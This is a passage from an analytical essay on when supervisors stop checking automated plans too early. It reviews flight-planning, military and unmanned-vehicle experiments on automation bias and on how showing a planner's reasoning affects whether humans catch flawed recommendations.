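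The two explanations can be hard to separate. *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology*, a study of physicians' own accounts of their reasoning, again found premature closure among the most common errors, but notes that weak diagnostic skills may sometimes cause it. A new dispatcher who doesn't know that closure data can be a day old has no reason to look for a date. Explaining this once might solve the problem, whereas advice to keep looking would achieve little.

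### When is a check worth making?

A fair test of whether someone stopped too soon should depend on what they could have known at the time. Let p be the chance that the plan is sound, L the loss from a flawed plan that nobody catches, c the cost of checking, and d the catch rate, which here is the chance that the check reveals a flaw if there is one. Without a check, the average loss is (1 − p) × L. With a check, it is c + (1 − p) × (1 − d) × L, because the check has a cost and some flaws still get through. Checking is worthwhile when it makes the total smaller, which happens when:

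(1 − p) × d × L > c

Suppose a flawed route delays the van by 60 minutes, and checking the route against the city's closure map takes 4 minutes and catches 80% of flawed routes. If the software's routes are sound on 90% of mornings, then 100 mornings include 10 flawed routes. Checking every morning takes 400 minutes and catches 8 of the 10, which saves 480 minutes. The net gain is 80 minutes, or 0.8 minutes per morning.

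| Case | Chance that the route is sound (p) | Catch rate (d) | Average loss avoided | Net gain from checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.90 | 0.8 | 4.8 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| More reliable software | 0.95 | 0.8 | 2.4 minutes | −1.6 minutes |
| Reading the plan first halves the catch rate | 0.90 | 0.4 | 2.4 minutes | −1.6 minutes |

With a catch rate of 0.8, checking breaks even when p is about 0.917, so by this test skipping the check is a mistake only when p is lower than that. A dispatcher who skips it when p is 0.95 and then loses an hour at the bridge is unlucky but has not made a mistake. Skipping it when p is 0.90 is a small mistake, even if the bridge turns out to be open.

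In medicine, PSNet puts typical estimates of the diagnostic error rate at 10–15%, so a working diagnosis may be about as reliable as the routes in the starting case. But the stakes are usually much higher, because a missed disease can do far more harm than a lost hour. That makes a quick test worthwhile even when the diagnosis is very likely to be right.

**A weakened check can make checking look pointless.** Suppose a dispatcher who reads the plan first catches only 40% of flawed routes, down from 80%. The dispatcher might keep looking at the places the plan has made prominent, as the chess players did, or might see the closure notice and explain it away. The size of this drop is invented, but the results follow from the formula. Over 100 mornings, checking still takes 400 minutes but now saves only 240. A manager who looked at those figures could reasonably conclude that the checks waste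 time and cancel them. Yet the same four-minute check would save more time than it takes if the dispatcher examined the map before reading the plan and caught 80% of the flaws again.

**Visible reasons can also change how sound the plan seems.** Suppose the check still catches 80% of flawed routes and 90% of routes are sound, but the message "no closures on this route" leads the dispatcher to believe that 95% are. The dispatcher now expects a check to lose 1.6 minutes and skips it, when it would gain 0.8. An accurate record of how often the routes turn out to be sound would correct the dispatcher's overestimate, but it would not help a dispatcher whose check has become weaker.

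An inflated estimate does harm only if it pushes the dispatcher's confidence past the break-even point. If the van carried medical samples and a flawed route wasted 300 minutes, the break-even point would be about 0.983. A dispatcher who put the chance that the route was sound at 0.95 would still check it, but one who put it at 0.99 would skip the check and lose an average of 20 minutes per morning if the true figure was 0.90.

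The higher estimate may also be justified. If the software shows "no closures on this route" only when it has checked closures thoroughly, then 95% of routes with that message might be sound, and stopping would be right. So an experimenter who finds that people search less after reading the reasons can't conclude that they are making an error without knowing how reliable the plans with those reasons were.

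The formula makes checking look better than it is because it leaves out false alarms and repair time. If the check led the dispatcher to drop 5% of sound routes, and replanning each one took 20 minutes, the replanning would take an average of 0.9 minutes per morning, more than the 0.8 minutes gained by checking. If repairing a flawed route took 10 minutes, each flaw caught would save only 50 minutes, and checking would take as much time as it saved.

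The formula also treats checking as a single decision, but a real search involves many small ones. A ten-second look at just the canal bridge would be worthwhile even if 99% of routes were sound, provided it caught at least 28% of the flawed ones. So a dispatcher who decides against the four-minute comparison still has to decide whether a shorter check is worth making.

### Can anchoring be a sensible use of effort?

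*The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues, 2017) applies a similar calculation to anchoring. In its model, a person starts from the anchor and considers small changes to the estimate, one at a time. The person is more likely to accept a change if it leads to a more probable value. After enough steps, the estimate would be correct on average and the starting point would no longer matter. But every step takes time. The best number of steps balances the time spent against the expected error, and Lieder and colleagues calculate that this number is very small. Someone who used their time as well as possible would therefore still end up too close to the anchor. Starting from the anchor can also be sensible, because the numbers people mention in ordinary conversation are usually relevant.

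The same team tested the model in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (2017). Online participants predicted when a commuter's bus would leave, using the timetable and ten earlier departures. They earned points for each prediction, but in some rounds they lost 30 points for every second they took, and in some they lost 10 points for every unit of error. The researchers estimated how far people had moved from their starting point towards the actual departure time.

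In the first experiment, people chose their own starting points. They moved 57.8% of the way to the actual departure time when they lost points only for errors, and 19.6% when they lost points only for taking time. In the second experiment, people first had to say whether the bus would leave before or after a suggested time, which gave them an anchor. They then moved 44.4% and 24.5% of the way, respectively. Nobody could know exactly when a particular bus would leave, so even a perfect forecaster would not have moved the whole way. The percentages are therefore a poor measure of bias, but the differences between them show that people put in more effort when errors were penalized more heavily, and less when time was.

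This seems to conflict with the river experiment, but Röseler and colleagues imposed a time limit, while Lieder and colleagues penalized people for taking longer and let them decide how long to take.

People can adjust their effort in the right direction without stopping at the best point. The bus experiments used only two levels for each cost, so they can't show that people respond to costs as finely as the model says they should. Participants also saw the costs on the screen, and learned after every prediction how far off they had been and how many points they had earned. But a dispatcher who skips the map on a morning when the road is open learns nothing about the risk they took.

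The participants also spent the checking time and suffered the results of their mistakes themselves, while in a parcel depot these may fall on different people. The dispatcher spends four minutes on the check, but the hour lost to a flawed route falls mostly on the driver and the customers. When 90% of routes are sound, a check that catches 80% of flawed routes saves an average of 4.8 minutes. If the dispatcher feels only a quarter of the loss, the check seems to save just 1.2 minutes. Skipping it would then be rational for the dispatcher, even though the depot as a whole would lose time.

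## What happened when pilots were shown a computed route first?

Airline crews often have to change route after take-off, for example because a storm has moved. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) tested whether pilots explore and judge their options differently when software computes a route for them.

The study included 30 commercial pilots from eight major airlines, who averaged 9,300 hours of airline flying. Each pilot learned to use the Flight Planning Testbed, an experimental tool with two screens, and then solved four cases with it. One screen showed a map with the aircraft, possible routes, the current weather and a one-hour forecast. The other showed the turbulence on each leg of a route and compared up to four routes by arrival time and remaining fuel. The pilots thought aloud while the computer logged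 their actions, according to *Enroute Flight Planning*, a progress report on the project by Smith and McCoy (1991). After the last case, the pilots assessed the full range of possible routes, including those they had not explored.

The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions of the tool. In the sketching version, pilots drew a route by clicking on one navigation point after another, and the software worked out the altitudes, times and fuel. Pilots with the on-request version could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within those limits. The automatic version had the same tools as the on-request version, but every case opened with a computed route on the map. Pilots in this group heard that the route was "based on constraints of no turbulence and no precipitation", and that they could accept it, keep the original route or develop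 their own. All three groups could open the same weather data and solved the cases in the same order.

Each number in the table is out of ten pilots. A pilot "worked out" a route if they had an actual flight plan for it on the screen.

| Case and behaviour | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: chose the computed route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Case 1: worked out routes on both sides of the storm | 4 | 0 | 0 |
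| Case 2: chose the faster northern side | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Case 2: worked out routes on both sides | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Case 3: chose the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Case 3: worked out routes of more than one kind | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Case 4: chose the northern side | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Case 4: worked out routes of more than one kind | 6 | 5 | 9 |

### When the computed route was sound

In Case 1, a flight from Portland to Northbrook, near Chicago, faced a solid line of thunderstorms too tall to fly over. All 30 pilots went north of the storms, but most of the pilots who sketched a route stayed farther from them than the computed route did.

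Layton and colleagues trace this difference to one choice. At a navigation point north-west of the storm, a pilot could turn towards the destination or stay north for another leg. The sketchers had to choose the next leg themselves, so they zoomed in and saw that the shorter leg ran near the forecast storm. This led them to consider that the forecast might be wrong, and one talked about what would happen "if the system moved further north". Six of the ten took a more cautious path.

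Eighteen of the 20 pilots who could get a computed route looked at the finished line on the national map and decided it was fine. Many never displayed the airways the route followed. One pilot asked the software for a route without turbulence or rain, checked the time and fuel, and accepted it. Nothing the pilot said aloud suggested they had considered that the forecast might be wrong.

These pilots considered fewer alternatives, but they didn't clearly look at less weather information. Nine of the ten in the automatic group opened the radar and nine opened the map of weather fronts, the same as among the sketchers. The one clear difference was that all ten sketchers opened the chart of airways, which they needed to draw a route, while only five pilots in the automatic group did.

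Pilots in the on-request group could study the weather before asking for a route, yet they behaved almost exactly like those who had one from the start, so the timing of the plan doesn't explain the result. One on-request pilot looked at the radar, decided to go north, and then asked for a route, which looked "like about what I would have in mind". Case 1 is therefore mainly evidence that drawing a route makes pilots think about different things than reviewing one does.

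Exploring less widely also did no harm here. Layton and colleagues considered the computed route and the more cautious ones reasonable. Two sketchers wasted some fuel by leaving the original route later than they could have.

Case 2 shows more clearly how computed routes can help. On a flight from Oakland to Joliet, pilots could pass a line of storms on either side. The southern storm looked smaller, but the winds made the northern route faster. Four of the ten sketchers went south, which used about 3% more fuel and took about 8 minutes longer. Three of the sketchers never opened the wind map. In the on-request group, only three pilots opened the map, but nine went north.

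Eight sketchers worked out routes on both sides of the storm. Four pilots in the automatic group did the same, and all four ended up on the better side. Looking at more alternatives did not make up for missing the winds.

### When the computed route was poor

Layton and colleagues designed Case 3 so that the automatic suggestion would be bad. On a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, thunderstorms covered a wide area and some reached 43,000 feet, but the aircraft could climb only to 33,000. When set to avoid all turbulence and rain, the software produced an eastern route through a forecast gap between two severe storms. Summer storms in Texas are volatile, and these two could have grown together. The software did not account for that risk because it treated the forecast as certain. If a pilot allowed light turbulence and rain, the software produced a western route, which was better.

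The automatic group therefore had partial transparency. They knew which constraints the route satisfied but hadn't been told how the software treated forecasts. They could still find the flaw, because the storms were on the map and airline pilots know forecasts can be wrong. Smith and McCoy report that the four pilots in this group who chose the eastern route concluded in the debriefing that it was a very poor choice.

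At least three of those four pilots had considered alternatives to the eastern route, since nine of the ten in the automatic group worked out routes of more than one kind. Only five sketchers and three on-request pilots did so. The groups showed no clear differences in the weather information they opened, and all 30 pilots looked at the radar.

One pilot in the automatic group compared the eastern route with the original one before looking at any weather. He then sketched a western route, saw that the forecast showed moderate turbulence up to 29,000 feet over the last third of the flight, and rejected it. He took the eastern route but said in the debriefing that he preferred the western one. Several others in this group also rejected a western route because of turbulence at some altitudes, saw no other plausible option, and accepted the suggestion. An on-request pilot who found moderate turbulence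 on a western route raised the altitude of the affected leg and kept the route.

This looks more like biased evaluation than a search that ended too early. The pilots rejected the western route for a single fault, but they didn't ask what would happen to the eastern route if the forecast was wrong. The relevant information was on the screen, but they didn't use it to question the plan they had seen first.

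However, the pilots may have been using a general shortcut rather than showing a bias towards the suggestion itself. Layton and colleagues describe their strategy as what Tversky called elimination by aspects, in which people reject an option because it fails on one criterion, without comparing its overall merits with those of the others. The only sketcher who chose the eastern route used the same shortcut without any suggestion from the software. He chose one leg at a time and ruled out the west because the forecast map showed storms near Pueblo, although the current map, which mattered more so early in the flight, showed none there. He never compared the two routes as a whole, and in the debriefing he too said that the western one was clearly better.

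The way the software chose its route may also have made that route look better. It selected the eastern route because the forecast showed no turbulence or rain along it, so a pilot who then compared the routes on forecast turbulence was reusing one of the software's criteria. This could favor the eastern route even if the pilot read all the evidence fairly. The experiment didn't test this explanation, since everyone in the automatic group heard about the constraints.

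Having a fallback also matters. A pilot in the automatic group who rejected an alternative still had a complete route on the screen. A sketcher who rejected a western route had no plan and had to draw another, and two sketchers made six attempts before choosing. Pilots in the automatic group may therefore have stopped searching too early, after considering a first alternative but before trying a better version of it, such as the same western route at a higher altitude.

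The count of nine pilots may also overstate how much they explored. The researchers probably counted the suggested route as one kind. If so, a pilot in the automatic group had to work out only one other kind to be included, while a pilot who sketched routes had to draw two.

Unlike the experiments on predecisional distortion, this one didn't measure the slant directly, so it has to be inferred from what pilots said and did. The inference is reasonable, but it can't show whether pilots underrated the western route, overrated the eastern one, or never thought about the risk between the storms.

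Case 4 adds little evidence. On a flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans, pilots had to avoid an isolated storm near Dallas. The southern route took 3 more minutes and about 2% more fuel, but the northern route broke the pilots' rule of thumb to pass upwind of thunderstorms. Seven pilots in the automatic group chose the northern route, which the software suggested, compared with five in each of the other groups. That difference could easily be due to chance. Pilots also disagreed about how much extra time and fuel the safer route was worth, so preferring the suggested route wasn't necessarily a mistake.

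### Why "overreliance" explains little

Layton and colleagues consider it too shallow to say that the pilots who took the eastern route relied too much on the computer, because this doesn't explain what led them to accept a bad suggestion. It also implies that they accepted it blindly, whereas pilots in the automatic group made and evaluated alternatives.

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer report on the same experiment, Smith, McCoy and colleagues argue that an automatic suggestion affects both the options people generate and how they evaluate them. Their explanation of Case 1 is more specific, that drawing the route leg by leg made pilots question the forecast.

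Making pilots do more of the planning, as a designer might to correct too much trust, would not always prevent a poor choice. The sketcher who chose the eastern route had done all the planning himself, and another sketcher flew so far around the storms that he used 24% more fuel than the western route required. If the problem is instead that nothing prompts pilots to question the forecast, designers can look for other ways to prompt them to do so, such as showing several routes to choose from.

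The researchers remark that they had unintentionally behaved like the pilots in the automatic group. Before the experiment, they predicted that pilots given automatic suggestions would think less about uncertain forecasts. But they did not realise that this applied to Case 1, so they did not foresee that sketchers would take a more cautious route there.

The explanation for Case 1 still needs a direct test, because the researchers worked it out afterwards from what pilots said and which displays the pilots had to use. An experimenter could give every pilot the same computed route and require half of them to inspect it leg by leg at close range. If those pilots questioned the forecast as often as pilots who sketched their own routes, the benefit would come from close inspection, and pilots would not need to draw the route themselves.

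### How much weight can the result bear?

Smith and colleagues state that one version of the tool caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor route, the eastern one. Four of the ten pilots in the automatic group chose it, against one of the ten in the sketching group. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.30. If the version made no difference and five of these 20 pilots were going to choose the eastern route anyway, a split at least this uneven would occur about 30% of the time. Adding the on-request group makes the comparison seven of 20 against one of ten, and the p-value is still about 0.21.

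The experiment was too small to detect even a large effect reliably, so this result doesn't show that the suggestion had no effect. If the true rates were 10% and 40%, a comparison of ten pilots with ten would produce a statistically significant difference only about 15% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would have required nearly 40 pilots in each group. There is stronger evidence that the versions changed how pilots explored. The number of pilots who worked out more than one kind of route differed by a statistically significant amount in Cases 1 and 3, although in opposite directions.

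The number of on-request pilots who chose the eastern route is also uncertain. In December 1991, Smith and McCoy reported that none of the nine pilots tested so far in that group had chosen it. The final paper reports three out of ten. One more pilot can't account for that change, so the researchers must have reclassified some routes, or one of the reports contains an error. The count matters because this group is the closest the experiment comes to testing timing. If none of them chose the eastern route, asking for a route after studying the weather would look much safer than having one from the start, but if three did, there is almost no difference.

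Even that comparison would not isolate the effect of timing, because the software could show the two groups different routes. An on-request pilot who allowed light turbulence and rain got the better western route, while every pilot in the automatic group started with the eastern one. No group drew its own route before seeing the software's, so the experiment can't separate the effect of seeing a plan first from the effect of seeing it at all.

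Case 3 always came after two cases in which the computed route was sound, which may also have increased pilots' trust in the third route. Because the researchers chose the cases deliberately, the results can't show how often such a tool would give bad advice in actual use, or whether the fuel and time it saved on ordinary days would be worth the added risk.

### Repeating the test with dispatchers and military planners

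*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* (Layton, McCoy and colleagues, 1993) describes an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan and monitor flights from the ground. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) combines the dispatchers' results with those of the 30 pilots. "Brittleness" is software's tendency to fail in situations its designers did not allow for, such as a forecast that turns out wrong.

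The 1997 paper concludes that seeing a computer's recommendation early in their own thinking can affect how people assess the situation and evaluate alternatives. A poor recommendation can strongly influence them to make a poor decision. This supports the view that the recommendation does more than cut their search short. But more than half of the people in the combined study were pilots from the original study, so only the dispatchers provide new evidence.

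In *Weasel*, Hayes, Larson and Ravinder tested whether the 1997 paper's finding held in military planning. By their account, that paper found that people were less likely to adopt the software's flawed routes if they explored the problem themselves first. Their own software, Weasel, lists actions an enemy might take, given the terrain and a set of assumptions. Eighteen members of the US armed forces each worked through three scenarios. In one, they saw Weasel's list before making their own. In the other two, they made a list by hand first, then saw Weasel's and could either revise their own or choose between the two.

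In one scenario, Weasel's list was flawed because it left out every plan in which the enemy guarded all the approaches. Two evaluators with army experience scored the planners' lists, and the average quality in that scenario did not fall when planners had Weasel's help. But some of the planners who had its help repeated the omission. The paper reports three such planners in one place and five in another, compared with one who made the same omission working by hand.

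Four of the five had made their own lists before seeing Weasel's, so working alone first did not appear to protect them. The design implies that about 12 planners worked in that order on the flawed scenario and about six saw Weasel's list first, so the rates were roughly four in 12 and one in six. These numbers are too small to show that either order was safer. But since only one planner had made the omission by hand, at least three of the four seem to have gone from a list without the flaw to one with it. That is closer to automation bias than to anchoring, because their own list came first.

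Hayes and colleagues suggest that a difference in the kind of flaw may explain why average quality fell in the flight experiment but not in theirs. Weasel's list was incomplete, so a planner could keep everything on it and add what was missing. The eastern route was a single risky plan, and a pilot who recognised the danger had to replace most of it.

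## Does showing part of a planner's reasoning make early commitment more likely?

Every pilot in the 1994 automatic group heard which constraints the computed route satisfied, so the results can't show what effect this had. Later researchers varied how much of a planner's reasoning people saw. There are three competing predictions about the effect of showing more of it.

Showing more of the plan's basis may always help, because each added piece gives the supervisor another chance to notice a flaw. A middle amount may be best, because reasons help until the display holds more than a busy person can use. Or a middle amount may be worst, as the early commitment hypothesis implies, because a few good reasons persuade the supervisor without exposing the flaw. The table gives invented figures for how often supervisors would catch the flaw under each prediction.

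| Prediction | Plan only | Plan and some reasons | Plan and its full basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| More always helps | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| A middle amount is best | 50% | 80% | 60% |
| A middle amount is worst | 50% | 35% | 80% |

To test whether showing more reasoning always helps people catch flawed plans, or whether showing part of it is best or worst, an experiment needs flawed plans and three displays that show the plan alone, the plan with part of the reasoning, and the plan with all of it. The plan-only display is needed to distinguish "more always helps" from "partial reasoning is worst", because both predict that people catch more flawed plans with full reasoning than with partial reasoning. "More always helps" and "partial reasoning is best" both predict a higher catch rate with partial reasoning than with the plan alone, so distinguishing them requires the full display.

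### Choosing plans for unmanned vehicles

The 2018 paper on the SAT model describes two experiments from IMPACT, a US military project on controlling teams of unmanned vehicles. In the first, 53 students defended a simulated base (a task also described by Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020). The software offered two plans for each mission and recommended one, correctly in 5 of 8 missions. One display gave the reasoning behind the plans, a second added predicted outcomes, and a third also showed how uncertain the predictions were. Accuracy was lowest with the reasoning alone and highest with predictions and uncertainty added. The display accounted for about 17% of the variation in accuracy that remained after removing stable differences between students (F(2,104) = 10.31, partial η² = 0.17).

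This counts against the prediction that a middle amount is best, at least over the range these displays covered. It fits the other two predictions equally well. Every display included the reasoning, so the experiment can't show that partial transparency is worse than none. Accuracy also counts both accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones, so a rise in accuracy doesn't establish that students rejected a larger share of the wrong ones. A student who followed every recommendation would have scored 62.5%, and one who distrusted the software could have improved just by agreeing more often.

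It isn't clear that seeing reasons makes people trust a planner more, either. *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* describes an experiment with a similar task, in which the agent recommended a first and a second plan at three levels of transparency. According to Bhaskara's review, trust rose only when people saw uncertainty information. In another experiment in the review, the reasoning raised trust and the uncertainty information did not. If seeing reasons reliably made people think a plan had been examined enough, trust should have risen with the reasoning in both experiments.

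In the second IMPACT experiment, 26 participants could revise their choice after an update, which makes the task closer to early commitment because someone who had settled too soon might ignore the update. The researchers varied how the agent framed its messages and how much it explained. Wohleber, Stowers and colleagues (2017), in *Effects Of Agent Transparency And Communication Framing On Human-Agent Teaming*, report that "critical framing" improved people's perception of the agent and their trust in it at every level of transparency, though higher trust is only helpful if the plan is good. The effects of framing were especially pronounced when transparency was low, so wording may matter more when people have little else to go on.

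*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) compared a plan-only display with two that also gave reasons. In each of two experiments, 60 people moved a simulated convoy through a town while watching for armed targets and answering a commander's messages. Software called RoboLeader suggested 18 route changes over three missions, and 6 of the suggestions were wrong. One group of 20 saw only the suggestion, a second also saw the reason for it, such as dense fog, and a third saw the suggestion, the reason and how long ago the report had come in. In the first experiment, the map marked events only on the current route. In the second, it also marked events on the suggested route, and RoboLeader's explanations covered both routes and how it had weighed each event.

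| Result | Suggestion only | Suggestion and reason | Suggestion, reason and time of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Experiment 1: catch rate | 46% | 81% | 56% |
| Experiment 1: right suggestions rejected, out of 12 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Experiment 2: wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Experiment 2: catch rate | 83% | 85% | 75% |

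The first experiment is the clearest support for the prediction that showing a middle amount of reasoning is best, and it is direct evidence against the prediction that it is worst. The group shown reasons accepted significantly fewer wrong suggestions than either of the other groups. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they rejected right suggestions, so the group shown reasons was not just rejecting everything.

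The reasons may have helped because people could tell from them what to check. The commander's messages confirmed or denied activity in the area, so someone who read "dense fog" knew which message would settle the question. But a dispatcher who reads the van's reason, "no closures on this route", can't tell from it that the closure data is a day old. This explanation is an inference, since the experiment did not compare reasons that point towards a flaw with reasons that point away from it.

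The plan-only group's low catch rate is also hard to interpret. Wright and colleagues had told participants that the suggested route was at least as safe as the original. Accepting it would have seemed to carry little risk to someone who knew nothing else about it, so many people in this group may have had no good reason to refuse.

Adding the age of the closure data to the van's display might not help, because a similar piece of information, the time of the report, made people accept more wrong suggestions. Wright and colleagues think that the time made the message ambiguous and began to overwhelm people. But neither workload ratings nor pupil size, another sign of mental effort, differed significantly between the groups. Another possibility is that the extra detail made RoboLeader look more thorough. People who saw the time trusted RoboLeader more than those who saw only the reason (61.6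 against 54.4 on a scale from 12 to 84), even though they caught fewer errors. If the extra detail did persuade people, the effect described in the hypothesis came from the fullest display rather than the partial one.

In the second experiment, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Even people who saw no reasons accepted an average of 1.00 wrong suggestions, compared with 3.25 in the first experiment. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different people, but information about the suggested route seems to have helped about as much as an explanation did in the first experiment.

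Wright and colleagues also tracked participants' eye movements, but used the number and length of fixations to measure workload. Those totals don't show whether people who were given a reason spent less time looking at the map or the commander's messages. Decision times don't show this either, because a quick answer can mean an easy decision or a careless one.

### What pilots opened before accepting a diversion

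NASA's Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner recommends an airport when an aircraft can't land at its planned destination. In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues logged what 12 airline pilots looked at before following the planner's advice or choosing another airport. All but one had more than 10,000 hours of flight experience. From a simulated ground station, each pilot had to divert six aircraft under time pressure in each of six scenarios, for a total of 432 diversions.

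The simplest display showed the recommended runway with basic details such as its length and distance. The next added the chance of landing on the first attempt, for example 55%. The fullest also explained which factors along the route and during the approach and landing contributed to that figure. With every display, pilots could open the weather broadcasts and approach charts that the planner had used and ask for its assessment of any other airport.

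With the simplest display, pilots opened the weather or the chart for the recommended airport 62–65% of the time. With the other two displays, they did so 28–44% of the time, a statistically significant drop. Whether they looked at other airports depended on the aircraft's risk level. The best option had at least an 80% chance of success for low-risk aircraft and a 40–65% chance for high-risk aircraft.

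| Share of diversions in which pilots looked at other airports | Recommendation only | With chance of success | With chance of success and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk aircraft | 74% | 38% | 37% |
| High-risk aircraft | 73% | 76% | 78% |

This is the most direct evidence that transparency can cut a search short, but the reduction came from a single reassuring percentage. Pilots searched about as much with the full explanation as with the percentage alone, and Sadler and colleagues conclude that the explanatory statements played little or no part in the decision to check.

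It may also have been sensible to investigate less. A pilot with six aircraft to land can't investigate all of them equally, and the percentage showed which ones needed attention. The recommended airport was always the planner's lowest-risk option, so a wider search had no flawed recommendations to catch, and pilots lost nothing by skipping a check under the break-even test for checking.

The pilots couldn't have known that in advance, though. For high-risk aircraft, they also checked the planner's sources less often, but they kept looking at other airports. Sadler and colleagues infer that the pilots trusted the planner's risk estimate but didn't trust that it had found the best option. If so, an error in the estimate would be dangerous. For about two thirds of low-risk aircraft with a displayed percentage, the pilot opened neither the weather broadcast nor the approach chart for the recommended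 airport. If one of those percentages had been based on old weather data, the pilot would have had little chance of noticing.

Less searching did not clearly lead to more agreement. According to the abstract, agreement rose with transparency, but the test in the results was not significant (p > 0.10). Agreement was already high, between 73% and 95%, and 12 pilots are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Still, recording only whether pilots accepted the recommendation would have missed the change in how they decided.

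### More right plans accepted, but not more flaws caught

Reviews of this research are mostly favourable to transparency. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) reviewed 17 experiments in safety-critical fields, just over half of them military, and found an overall trend towards a benefit. Transparency appeared to improve performance without adding mental workload when people were responding to an agent's proposals. They also describe two earlier, smaller reviews in which more transparency did not consistently help.

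The common caution that too much transparency lowers performance rests on narrow evidence. Bhaskara's review of five studies reaches that conclusion, but both studies it cites for a decline came from Wright's team. In the IMPACT experiment, which had 53 students, performance improved with more transparency.

*Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, in which transparency produced a large improvement in accuracy and a medium improvement in speed, but also made people depend more on the automation. Some experiments found no benefit. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, where the situation kept changing while people decided, transparency made no significant difference to any measure of performance. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* notes that in some studies transparency made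 people more inclined to agree with the automation, so they used it less accurately.

Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) separate the two kinds of accuracy in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*. In two experiments, with 73 and 88 students, people chose which of two unmanned vehicles to send on a mission. The software recommended one and was right 80% of the time. A low-transparency display showed how heavily the software weighted speed, fuel and the risk of discovery. A high-transparency display also showed how it had scored each vehicle. When the software had failed to account for something, such as rain on a vehicle's path, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on the software's graph, so a careful person could have found the error by comparing the two.

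In the first experiment, students accepted 92% of the right recommendations with the high-transparency display and 88% with the low-transparency one. They also became more biased towards agreeing. The share of wrong recommendations they rejected did not change significantly in either experiment, and neither experiment found a significant overall improvement in telling right advice from wrong. Tatasciore and colleagues pooled these results with four earlier data sets from the same research programme. Across all six, high transparency improved people's ability to tell right advice from wrong, but this was because they accepted more right advice, not because they rejected more wrong advice.

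In some missions of the same experiments, students could choose whether to open the fuller explanation. They opened it in only 39% of those missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, even though it took one click. They opened it more often when they had rated a mission as difficult, but not when the stakes were higher. Having this choice did not make their decisions more accurate. The clicks show how often students wanted an explanation, but not whether an explanation stopped them from looking elsewhere.

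Higher overall accuracy can be worth a lower catch rate, depending on how much harm a missed flaw does. Suppose 80 of 100 van routes are sound. Without the planner's reasons, a dispatcher accepts 70 sound routes and 6 flawed ones. With them, the dispatcher accepts 75 sound routes and 8 flawed ones. The share of correct decisions rises from 84% to 87%, while the share of flawed routes caught falls from 70% to 60%. The dispatcher rejects 17 routes instead of 24, which saves 140 minutes if each rejected route takes 20 minutes to replan. If each of the two extra flawed routes wastes 60 minutes, showing the reasons saves 20 minutes overall. If the van carries medical samples and each extra flawed route wastes 300 minutes, showing the reasons loses 460 minutes overall.

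### Why reasons can persuade without informing

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two reasons why people follow wrong automated advice: they overlook signs of an error, or they regard the system as better than their own judgement. An explanation could contribute to both by drawing attention to the factors it lists and making the system look competent.

Whether an explanation should raise a supervisor's confidence depends on how often it accompanies sound and flawed plans. By Bayes' rule:

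odds that the plan is sound, given the message = odds before the message × (chance of the message with a sound plan / chance of the message with a flawed plan)

If 90% of routes are sound, the odds that a route is sound are 9 to 1 before the dispatcher reads anything. Suppose the software prints "no closures on this route" with every recommendation, because it only recommends routes that its own database shows as open. The message is then equally likely to appear with a sound route or a flawed one, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds should stay at 9 to 1. A dispatcher who finds the message reassuring will accept more routes of both kinds.

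People who favour transparency can reply that this argument applies only to uninformative reasons. Suppose 90% of sound routes use closure data from this morning, but only 30% of flawed routes do, and the rest use yesterday's. If the odds that a route is sound start at 9 to 1, seeing this morning's date should raise them to 27 to 1, a 96% chance. Seeing yesterday's date should lower the chance to about 56%, because 10% of sound routes and 70% of flawed ones have that date. The dispatcher can then quickly accept routes based on this morning's data and check those based on yesterday's. Such information improves discrimination, the ability to tell sound plans from flawed ones.

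RoboLeader's reasons in the first convoy experiment seem to have worked this way, since people caught many more wrong suggestions without rejecting significantly more right ones. But informative evidence helps only if people use it. In the experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues, the missing rain symbol was good evidence of an error, but it didn't help people catch more errors. To notice that a symbol is missing, people have to deliberately compare the graph with the map, which is probably harder than checking a reason that mentions the fog.

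Confidence figures haven't been a reliable substitute for showing the reasoning. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that people used advice more accurately when they could see its basis, but not when they saw how confident the automation was. *Transparent systems, opaque results* also found no benefit from confidence estimates, but explaining beforehand how the aid worked raised both compliance and performance.

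The recommendation itself may also affect how people read the reasons. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, gave people no extra information, a medium amount or a high amount, with or without a recommendation. The extra information improved decisions only when it came with a recommendation, yet people seemed to scrutinise it more without a recommendation. This could mean that people given a recommendation use the reasons to confirm it, or that the information was too hard to use without one.

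### The experiment that is still missing

None of these studies tests the whole hypothesis. The NASA study recorded which information people opened at several levels of transparency, but none of its plans were flawed. The convoy experiments included flawed plans and a group that was shown no reasons for the plans, but they did not measure which information people consulted.

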